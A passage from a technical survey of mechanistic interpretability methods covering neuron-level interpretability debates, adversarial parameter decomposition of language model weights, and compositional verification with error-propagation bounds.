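Another risk of intervening on directions is that replacing the activity in a subspace can create "interpretability illusions", as Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023. Suppose neuron u carries some fact but affects nothing downstream, while the output depends on neuron v, which is always 0. Removing the direction (1, 1) from the activity (u, v) = (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because v is no longer 0, and a researcher might conclude that the network had been using the fact in u. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the definition rejects too much. This objection concerns only the definition, and an ablation can still push a network into states it never normally enters. That can happen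 with neurons too, but it is easy to overlook when a direction mixes a used neuron with an unused one.

### The case for neurons

If single neurons are understandable units, researchers could avoid much of this trouble. Cammarata argues that they are, and that the field turned away from them because it misread its early evidence.

Much of that evidence came from Inception V1. Its best-known puzzling neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, in which later neurons would recover the car feature from those dog neurons. Cammarata has since looked again and found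 no later neuron that reads the combination.

Cammarata also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and the data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but they weren't much more likely to combine unrelated things. They should have been if a shortage of neurons forced networks to do this.

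For language models, the evidence in the essay is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that appear to mix unrelated jobs seem to have picked them up by association during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But a determined reader can find an association between almost any two things, which weakens this explanation. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it.

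In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more rigorously on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In one test, described earlier, they removed the weakest 92% of activations. In another, they traced which components drive a neuron and which use its output, then grouped the neuron's firings by the circuits involved. Most neurons had either a single group or one group with far more effect than the rest.

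AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied, and the team checked how well these descriptions predicted the neuron's behaviour:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description undid 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
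- Agents could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 73% is the most informative figure for dividing a network, because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron while the model runs. The 95% is less impressive, because random text is easy to tell apart from, say, passages about Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

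Another group, Shone and Dunlap (2026), found partial support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts that seem unrelated, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name John in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In their second paper, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

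### Objections, and what readable neurons would leave open

The essay drew quick criticism. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

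The answer to that question determines whether neurons are good units for dividing a network, and evidence against superposition doesn't settle it. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can look mixed without superposition, when the features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. This is true of the copying network and perhaps of the tanh networks. Even if Cammarata is right about Inception V1, that wouldn't affect the results of Saha and colleagues, who didn't study superposition and got their clearest results from much smaller networks.

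A readable neuron may also belong to more than one part. A neuron that detects Colorado could help a model answer geography questions, write weather reports and spell place names, just as a fur detector helps to recognise both cats and dogs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can read them, but any part containing the fact would have to include many of them.

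The choice of test data is another concern. testingthewaters notes that this research was meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A small rise in average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about such cases.

The most detailed reply is about numbers. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test. The study covered 23 open models. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But the number they needed went up:

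| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left out the shared expert, which processes every token. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 8%, although 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, some of the neatness came from the router. Expert neurons looked selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead.

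A typical neuron may still have a short description. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons to process one token, and no one could follow that many descriptions at once, so researchers who choose neurons as their units would also have to group them into parts with narrow interfaces.

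## Testing parts by removing the others in every combination

Researchers have to find out which units the network uses on a given input, whatever kind of unit they choose. The usual test deletes every unit except the ones thought to matter, all at once, and checks whether the output stays the same. SAVED's parts and most circuits described so far rely on tests like this. But the test can mislead, because the deleted units' effects may have been cancelling out.

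Suppose that three components, K, A and B, add 10, 5 and −5 to an output:

| Components left in | Output |
|---|---|
| K, A and B | 10 |
| K | 10 |
| K and B | 5 |
| K and A | 15 |
| K, A and half of B | 12.5 |

Removing either A or B alone changes the output by 5, but removing both changes nothing. Someone who only removes them together would therefore wrongly conclude that K produces the output alone. If another input switches off B but not A, the output rises to 15, which K alone doesn't explain.

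Such cancellation may be common in pruned networks. A pruning method scores better if it deletes more components while the network still gives the right answer. A large network has thousands of components, so the method can easily find sets whose effects cancel.

### A stricter demand

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard. A set of components explains an input only if researchers can remove the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. To state this exactly, give each component c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for that input:

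```
strength of c:   m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) × r_c,    where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1
demand:          output with these strengths ≈ original output, for every choice of the r_c
```

A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. In the example, A and B must both have importance 1, because removing either one alone changes the output. If 20 components aren't needed for an input, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to keep some and delete the others, and the usual test tries only one of them.

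Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the demand has to be so strict. They consider a decomposition with one component for each training example. Each component gives the right output on its example by itself and is labelled important only there. One further component, never labelled important, makes the components add up to the network's real weights. This decomposition passes the usual test perfectly, but it is only a lookup table of the training data and can be built without looking inside the network.

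The smallest version is a network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. Each gets its own component with weight 2, and the further component has weight −4, so the total is still 2. These are the results for the input 1:

| Components left in | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 2 |
| The one for input 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The ones for inputs 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
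| The one for input 1 and the −4 | −2 | −2 |

Keeping everything and keeping only the important component both give the right answer, but the combinations in between don't. The lookup table therefore fails the any-combination test. A decomposition with one component of weight 2, important for all three inputs, passes.

### Merging explanations of single inputs

The stricter demand also allows researchers to merge explanations. Suppose the set S1 explains input x1 and the set S2 explains input x2. The union of the two sets then explains both:

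```
f(x1 | S1) ≈ f(x1 | S1 ∪ S2)     and     f(x2 | S2) ≈ f(x2 | S1 ∪ S2)
```

For x1, the union is S1 plus some components that x1 doesn't need, and the demand already covers that combination. The same argument works for x2. In the lookup table, by contrast, merging the components for inputs 1 and 2 gives a weight of 4, which doubles both outputs.

Researchers could therefore start with single prompts, merge the results to explain one behaviour, and continue towards the whole model. They can't do this with ordinary circuits. But merging doesn't make an explanation shorter, and it may grow until it contains most of the network. The test also varies the unneeded components only between fully removed and their normal strength, so it doesn't show how a part would respond to values it might receive on other inputs.

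### Splitting weights into pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues built adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) around this requirement. It divides a network's weights rather than its neurons or their activity. VPD has two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that uses random partial removals. Researchers tried both mainly on toy networks, though *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the random version to small transformers.

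VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which are the simplest matrices that do anything. A rank-one piece reads one number from its input, along a fixed direction V, and writes that number along a fixed direction U. There are many ways to split a matrix like this. Here are two for the first layer of the copying network, whose weights give the sum and the difference of the two inputs:

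```
one piece per input:     [1  1]     [1  0]     [0  1]
                         [1 -1]  =  [1  0]  +  [0 -1]

one piece per neuron:    [1  1]     [1  1]     [0  0]
                         [1 -1]  =  [0  0]  +  [1 -1]
```

For the inputs (1, 0), the split by input needs only the x1 piece, because the x2 piece multiplies zero and has no effect at any strength. The split by neuron needs both pieces. Summed over all four pairs of inputs, the split by input needs four pieces and the split by neuron needs five. VPD looks for splits that need few pieces per input, so it would favour the split by input, which also matches the network's two separate functions. VPD can use more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate computations in superposition.

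No one can try every combination of removals, so VPD trains the pieces against a sample of them. It also trains a second network, the importance network, to predict which pieces each token needs. Each training step works roughly like this:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text.
2. Feed its internal activity to the importance network, which gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token.
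3. Choose the pieces' strengths in two ways. Random masks pick each strength evenly between the piece's importance and 1. Adversarial masks start from some choice of strengths and follow the gradient towards the one that damages the output most.
4. Run the model with the weakened pieces and compare its next-token probabilities with the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical.
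5. Adjust the pieces and the importance network to lower the total loss.

Random masks alone miss the worst cases. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, an adversary could later find parts whose removal made the model perform worse than random guessing.

The total loss has five terms:

- **Adversarial reconstruction** is the divergence under adversarial masks.
- **Random reconstruction** is the divergence under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on and from concentrating only on the worst cases.
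- **Importance** adds up the importances, each raised to a power p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Without this term, the importance network could call every piece important and never fail.
- **Frequency** discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs. A piece that is important on n tokens in a batch adds n × log2(1 + n), so one piece important on 8 tokens costs 25.4, while two pieces important on 4 tokens each cost 18.6 together.
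- **Leftover** penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. VPD treats this difference as one more component that should never matter.

The pieces are simple, but the importance network is an eight-layer transformer that can also use later tokens in the text. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they studied. Researchers can inspect the tokens on which a piece matters and label the piece, but they don't have a simple rule that determines when it matters.

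### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which contain 28 million of these parameters, and left out the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. VPD started with 38,912 pieces and ended up using 9,972 of them. On average, 205 pieces are active at each token, or 2.1% of the 9,972.

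To measure how well the pieces reproduce the model, the team used the reduced model's loss and the share of pretraining compute it recovers. A share of 10% means the reduced model predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training.

| Strength of the pieces | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
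| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Strength equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The ablated models therefore recover between 8% and 27%. A sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 recovered 10%, although the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training compute. Random masks, which leave the unneeded pieces partly on, do better than deleting those pieces completely, so the pieces with an importance of 0 must still contribute something. The 205 active pieces are not directly comparable to the 14,000 neurons per token that inneratom-ai counted in a larger model, because inneratom-ai let the loss rise by only 2.9%, whereas keeping only the pieces with importance above 0 raises it by about 8.5%.

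VPD doesn't seem to invent pieces the way the lookup table does. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 (counting those active at least once per million tokens). They also trained transcoders, which use a large set of rarely active features to imitate an MLP, and these used nearly all the features they were given.

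Separate training runs don't produce the same pieces, though. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar one from a run with a different random seed. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score about 0.01. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. That would make it harder to divide the work among research groups, who would first have to agree on one set of pieces.

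The pieces don't correspond to individual attention heads either. In layer 1, one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights together make several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Both pieces are active on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Treating each head as a separate part would have split this mechanism across several parts.

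### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues ran two searches for the pieces that produce this prediction. The first kept as few pieces as possible while deleting all the others at once. The second also required the kept pieces to withstand random and adversarial masks.

| Pieces found | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | With the others at random strengths | With the others set by an adversary |
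|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two pathways. In one, pieces in the first layer's MLP detect something female about "princess", and attention in the last layer carries this information to the position of "lost". Removing the last piece of this pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely. The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

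The six pieces would count as a complete explanation by the usual test, but they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, which suggests that the search has removed pathways that favour other words. When an adversary can choose which of these pathways to leave on, the prediction collapses. A search using random masks found 14 pieces that failed just as badly against an adversary. Circuits pruned from transformers trained with very few connections have also failed checks of whether they match the original computation.

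The two pathways may still be right despite the failure, since their pieces match almost exactly the ones with the strongest influence in the larger graph. But the small graph leaves out other pieces that matter. The 150-piece graph is more complete but still not quite right, since an adversary can lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't try to explain most of its pieces.

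They repeated the search for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", and found 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces for the princess sentence, 95 also appear in this set at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost". This overlap is encouraging for merging explanations. They also found a six-piece graph for the prince sentence, which predicted "his" when run on the princess sentence. They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

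### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has its own function, researchers should be able to change that function without disturbing the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on six pieces in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of these pieces so that it wrote instead in the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

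Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on only 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The hand edit needed no training, and its effect was predictable from what the piece does. However, they say that they picked this example because the model had pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project with the same model, gives a little more evidence. In that project, fine-tuning a single piece labelled as exclusively German worked better than fine-tuning a broader selection.

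### How strict should the test be?

VPD doesn't fully meet its own demand. The table shows how far the model's predictions move from the original when an adversary has more steps to search for harmful removals among the supposedly unneeded pieces:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So with enough search, an adversary can make the model far worse than guessing uniformly, without changing any piece that VPD marks as fully important. A longer search might push the divergence above even the largest figure, and only a formal proof could rule that out.

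However, perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 inactive mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 1 in size (0.01 × √10,000), because random signs mostly cancel. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the total becomes about 50 (5,000 × 0.01). A description that ignored these mechanisms would work well in normal use but fail the strict test.

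This is the same problem as the cancelling pair, but with many small effects instead of two large ones, so there is no sharp line between a real flaw and harmless noise. Bushnaq and colleagues try to tell them apart by checking whether the same removals cause damage on many inputs. When they measure robustness, they make the adversary use one set of removals for all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't adapt to the noise in each text. The figures in the table already include this restriction, so noise peculiar to single texts probably doesn't fully explain them. The restriction doesn't help when researchers study a single sentence, so some of the 150 pieces for "her" may be there only to guard against noise.

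Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. For merging explanations, the relevant combinations are unions of pieces that real inputs use, which are a small fraction of the combinations an adversary can choose. Researchers could test these unions directly by combining the active pieces from two texts, running the network on each text with only the combined pieces, and checking the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future adversaries could focus on these unions.

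### From pieces to parts

Even a perfectly robust list of pieces would only show which weights matter, and not how they compute the answer. To connect the pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which estimate how much each piece influences each later one on a particular prompt:

```
influence of c' on c = (sensitivity of c to c') × (activity of c') × (importance of c')
```

The sensitivity is a gradient, so it describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0. The first token's share is 0.99995, which is so close to 1 that small changes in the score hardly affect it. With an importance of 1, the formula gives an influence of about 0.0005. But setting the score of 10 to zero would cut the share to 0.5, a change about a thousand times as large.

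An attribution graph also can't be run by itself, because its edges don't contain the functions that turn one piece's output into the next piece's input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say they haven't yet explained the model's computational graph. They know which values pass between pieces on one prompt, but not how each exit value depends on the entry values.

The pieces are also smaller than the parts that researchers want. Each belongs to a single weight matrix, while a mechanism usually runs through several. Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces by minimising the length of a description:

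```
cost = sum over groups i of  s_i × ( log2(k) + α × r_i )
```

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is active, and r_i is the number of pieces in it. A group is active if any of its pieces is. The constant α sets the penalty for large groups. With 1,024 groups, naming one takes 10 bits. If two pieces are each active on the same 100 tokens, merging them saves about 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits, because one name now identifies both. If they are active on separate sets of 100 tokens, merging saves nothing on names and adds 200α, because the description now includes both pieces on all 200 tokens.

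This method compares activity only at the same token, so it can miss a query piece and a key piece that work together at different positions. It also can't separate mechanisms that are always active together. Its objective doesn't count the values that pass between groups, so it doesn't favour narrow interfaces. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because single pieces were often easier to understand than they had expected.

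*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* (Mayner) compares ways of deciding which pieces belong together. In 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, grouping pieces that are important at the same time scored 0.99 at recovering the right groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best gradient-based alternative scored 0.25. The same method also did best on the 67-million-parameter model. Given "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", its selected groups alone restored 99.9% of what the model lost on "her" with all groups off, while the groups from two gradient-based methods restored almost nothing. However, its groups also disturbed unrelated text more, so they may not be very separate.

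Grouping can also change the result of the any-combination test. If A and B, which add 5 and −5, belong to the same part, that part adds nothing overall and researchers can remove any amount of it. VPD tests the pieces before grouping them, so its test is stricter than testing the finished parts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice, but they suggest grouping the pieces during training instead.

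### Trying larger models

In a May 2026 announcement, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The first independent evidence is less favourable. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

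For the readability score, a language model read four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. The editing score measures how well removing chosen pieces changes a target feature without changing others, compared with removing random pieces.

| Model | Readability, VPD (chance is 0.20) | Readability, ASPD | Editing, VPD (random is 1) | Editing, ASPD |
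|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were close to unreadable, and removing them worked no better than removing pieces at random. Cao and colleagues think this is because VPD learns partly from the model's final output, many layers after the matrix it is dividing. ASPD instead trains its pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, but adding this change to VPD made its pieces only slightly more readable. ASPD also ties each piece to a feature of the residual stream, so that the piece is on exactly when the feature is active.

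The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues report that the weight on importance usually needs tuning for each model. The editing test also measures changes in features found by a sparse autoencoder, which may favour ASPD because it learns its pieces together with similar features. Still, scoring at chance on readability is a poor result for a method meant to work at scale.

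ASPD achieves its scores by dropping the any-combination requirement. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's removal losses to a close relative of ASPD, found that the losses generally made it worse, and left them out. They don't report how ASPD's pieces behave when an adversary switches others on, so readable pieces could still fail in the way the lookup table does. No one has yet found pieces in a model with billions of parameters that people can read and that pass the any-combination test.

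## Combining what is known about each part

Researchers who had a good description of every part of a network would still have to work out what those descriptions imply about the whole network. A part may receive values that its description doesn't cover, and small errors in the descriptions may grow as they pass from part to part. People who prove that software and hardware work correctly have faced both problems for decades, and some of their methods apply to neural networks.

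### Matching the ranges

Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with the problem of coverage. For each part, someone states a range for the values coming in (the assumption) and a range for the values going out (the guarantee), and proves that the outputs stay in their range whenever the inputs do. For two parts in series, the rule is:

```
if    inputs in A  =>  part 1's outputs in I
and   inputs in I  =>  part 2's outputs in G
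then  inputs in A  =>  the whole network's outputs in G
```

Wherever one part feeds into another, the range proved for the first part's output must lie within the range assumed for the second part's input. If the proof for part 1 shows that a value is between 0 and 3, but the proof for part 2 assumes it is between 0 and 2, the two proofs together establish nothing about the whole network, even though each is correct. The condition on d in the four-neuron network, that a and b are always 0 or 1 and never both 1, was an assumption of this kind.

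*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed the method for systems that combine neural networks with ordinary components, and identified the choice of ranges as the main difficulty. If the range at an interface is too narrow, part 1's output can't be guaranteed to stay within it, and if it is too wide, nothing useful can be proved from it about part 2's output. Giving each value its own range also leaves out how the values are related. Suppose the inputs to the four-neuron network can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Then a, b and c each lie between 0 and 1. These ranges alone would allow d to reach 2.1, but d never exceeds 1, mainly because a and b are never both positive.

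*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for ranges with a tool called CoVeNN. In a small example, one input lies between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and CoVeNN must prove that one output always exceeds the other. It cuts the network in half, with two values passing from the first half to the second. A cautious calculation puts these values within ±5 and ±10, which is correct but too wide to complete the proof for the second half. Sampled inputs suggest ±2 and ±4, but other inputs produce values outside those ranges. CoVeNN then tries ±3 and ±5, which also fails, and uses the failed proof to work out how far to widen the ranges. This gives ±4 and ±7. CoVeNN can prove that the first half always stays within these ranges, and they are narrow enough to complete the proof for the second half.

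The main test covered 140 properties of seven image networks with up to 110 layers and 706,000 parameters. Each property stated that small changes to one particular image would not change its classification or, for networks that reconstruct images, would not spoil the reconstruction. CoVeNN proved 95 of the properties by cutting the networks into at most three parts. Without the step that adjusts the ranges, it proved only 45. Two leading verifiers working on the undivided networks proved 14 and 11, and often ran out of memory.

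These proofs cover whole networks, but each applies only to inputs close to one image, and they don't explain how the networks work. CoVeNN chooses narrow cuts where it can, but its parts are stretches of layers that fit in a graphics card's memory, and it describes each interface as a list of ranges that only a computer needs to read. As Lee and colleagues point out, verification researchers usually take a model as fixed and don't ask whether it divides into meaningful parts.

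Another option is to divide the system into parts before training it. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon train a few small networks beside a large one, and the system answers "yes" if any of these networks does. A computer can convert each small network into a logical diagram and check it completely. For example, if a small network provably ignores gender, then changing the gender on an application it approved won't change its "yes", so the system will still answer "yes" too. The proof about the small network therefore covers some of the whole system's decisions.

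On some datasets, the small networks covered more than 94% of the decisions that Brassart and Simon wanted to analyse, and the system can flag the rest for a person to check. But a "yes" covered by the guarantee can still be wrong. In a preliminary test on diabetes data, the small networks output "yes" in about 27% of the cases where the answer should have been "no", and the large network can't override them. The small networks also have to be very small. Converting one with 15 inputs and ten hidden neurons took 3.5 seconds, but with 25 inputs it took 45 minutes.

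### How errors grow from part to part

Most descriptions of parts are only approximately right. Suppose the first part computes f and the second computes g, and researchers describe them as f′ and g′. Let e₁ be the largest error in f′ and e₂ the largest error in g′. Let L₂ be a limit on how much g magnifies differences in its input, so that two inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.1 × L₂ apart. Then:

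```
total error = | g'(f'(x)) - g(f(x)) |
           <= | g'(f'(x)) - g(f'(x)) |  +  | g(f'(x)) - g(f(x)) |
           <=            e2             +         L2 × e1
```

If e₁ is 0.02, e₂ is 0.03 and L₂ is 5, the total error is at most 5 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.13. The limit e₂ has to hold for the slightly wrong values that f′ produces as well as for the values in the real network. Testing g′ only on values recorded from the real network doesn't fully check this.

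An error of 0.13 may be harmless. If a classifier's top two scores are more than 0.26 apart, errors of up to 0.13 in each can't change which is higher, so the combined description gives the same class as the network.

In a longer chain, every later part can magnify an error again. Suppose ten parts each double the incoming error and add 0.01 of their own. The total error is then at most 0.01 after one part, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23 after ten. The first part's error of 0.01 accounts for 5.12 of this, so accuracy matters most in the early parts. To keep the total below 0.1, each description would have to be accurate to about 0.0001.

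The magnification matters much more than the number of parts:

| Magnification by each part | Limit after 10 parts | Limit after 50 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 10.23 | about 11 trillion |

Accurate descriptions of a deep network's parts guarantee little about the whole network unless the parts hardly magnify errors. The arrangement of the parts also matters. If ten parts, each with an error of at most 0.01, run side by side and a final node adds their outputs, the total error is at most 0.10, because no part's error passes through another part. A division with few parts in series is therefore easier to reason about than a long chain.

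Transformers are long chains, and the residual stream makes the limit worse. Any error already in the stream passes through each block unchanged, and the block may add further error in response. *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) derives a limit for a simplified block, which magnifies an error by at most 1 plus the product of the magnifications of its components. For a stack of H blocks, the limit is this number raised to the power H. If the product were 0.5, twelve blocks could magnify an error by up to 1.5¹² ≈ 130.

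Errors in real transformers may grow less than this. The rule gives the limit for the worst case, where every error points in the direction that does the most damage, but actual errors may partly cancel or shrink. Proving a smaller limit requires showing why they do.

### Proofs and estimates

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved the error rule for any number of parts in series and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Andric also applied the rule to language models, replacing each transformer block and recording in a certificate how closely the replacement matched the original on a set of prompts. The rule is a theorem, but the errors that go into it were measured only on those prompts. Andric describes the certificates as summaries of experiments that anyone can rerun, not as guarantees for all inputs. The replacements use the same weights as the original blocks, so they don't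 simplify anything. The close match in TinyLlama's predictions therefore confirms that the copying worked, but is little evidence of how errors in a human explanation would combine.

A statistical estimate can still be useful. If researchers test a description on 1,000 random inputs and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. Estimates like this can also be added together. If ten descriptions each fail on at most 0.3% of the network's inputs and are otherwise exactly right, the combined description fails on at most 3%, since it can go wrong only where at least one of the ten does. The errors don't multiply, because this calculation counts failures and ignores their size. But the estimate doesn't cover inputs from a different source, and even with a failure rate of 0.3%, an attacker may be able to find an input on which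 the description fails.

A proof about one part of a network rules out failures within the range of inputs it covers, but it applies to the whole network only if the inputs that part receives from the other parts stay within that range. A proof about the whole network doesn't depend on this condition, although it may cover only a small set of inputs.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers to find circuits that provably match the full network over continuous ranges. They define two guarantees:

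```
varying the input:  | circuit(z, rest fixed) - network(z) | <= δ           for every z near the chosen images
varying the rest:   | circuit(x, rest set by z) - network(x) | <= δ        for every z in a stated range
```

When the input varies, the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero. When those components vary instead, the circuit runs on a chosen image x, while they take the values they would have if the network were processing a slightly different image z. For classifiers, the comparison uses the score of the correct class.

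To check a guarantee, Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit and the original network into a single larger network. They then use a verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check whether the difference between the outputs could ever exceed δ. The search starts with the full network and deletes one component at a time, keeping a deletion only if the verifier can prove that the difference stays within δ.

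They compared this with a search that checks only the chosen images, usually three from the same class. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters in the other networks. The table gives average results for the guarantee that varies the input:

| Task | Components | Circuit size, checked on images | Circuit size, proved | Image-checked circuits that hold over the range | Time per proved circuit |
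|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

(The paper's summary lists 31 components for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

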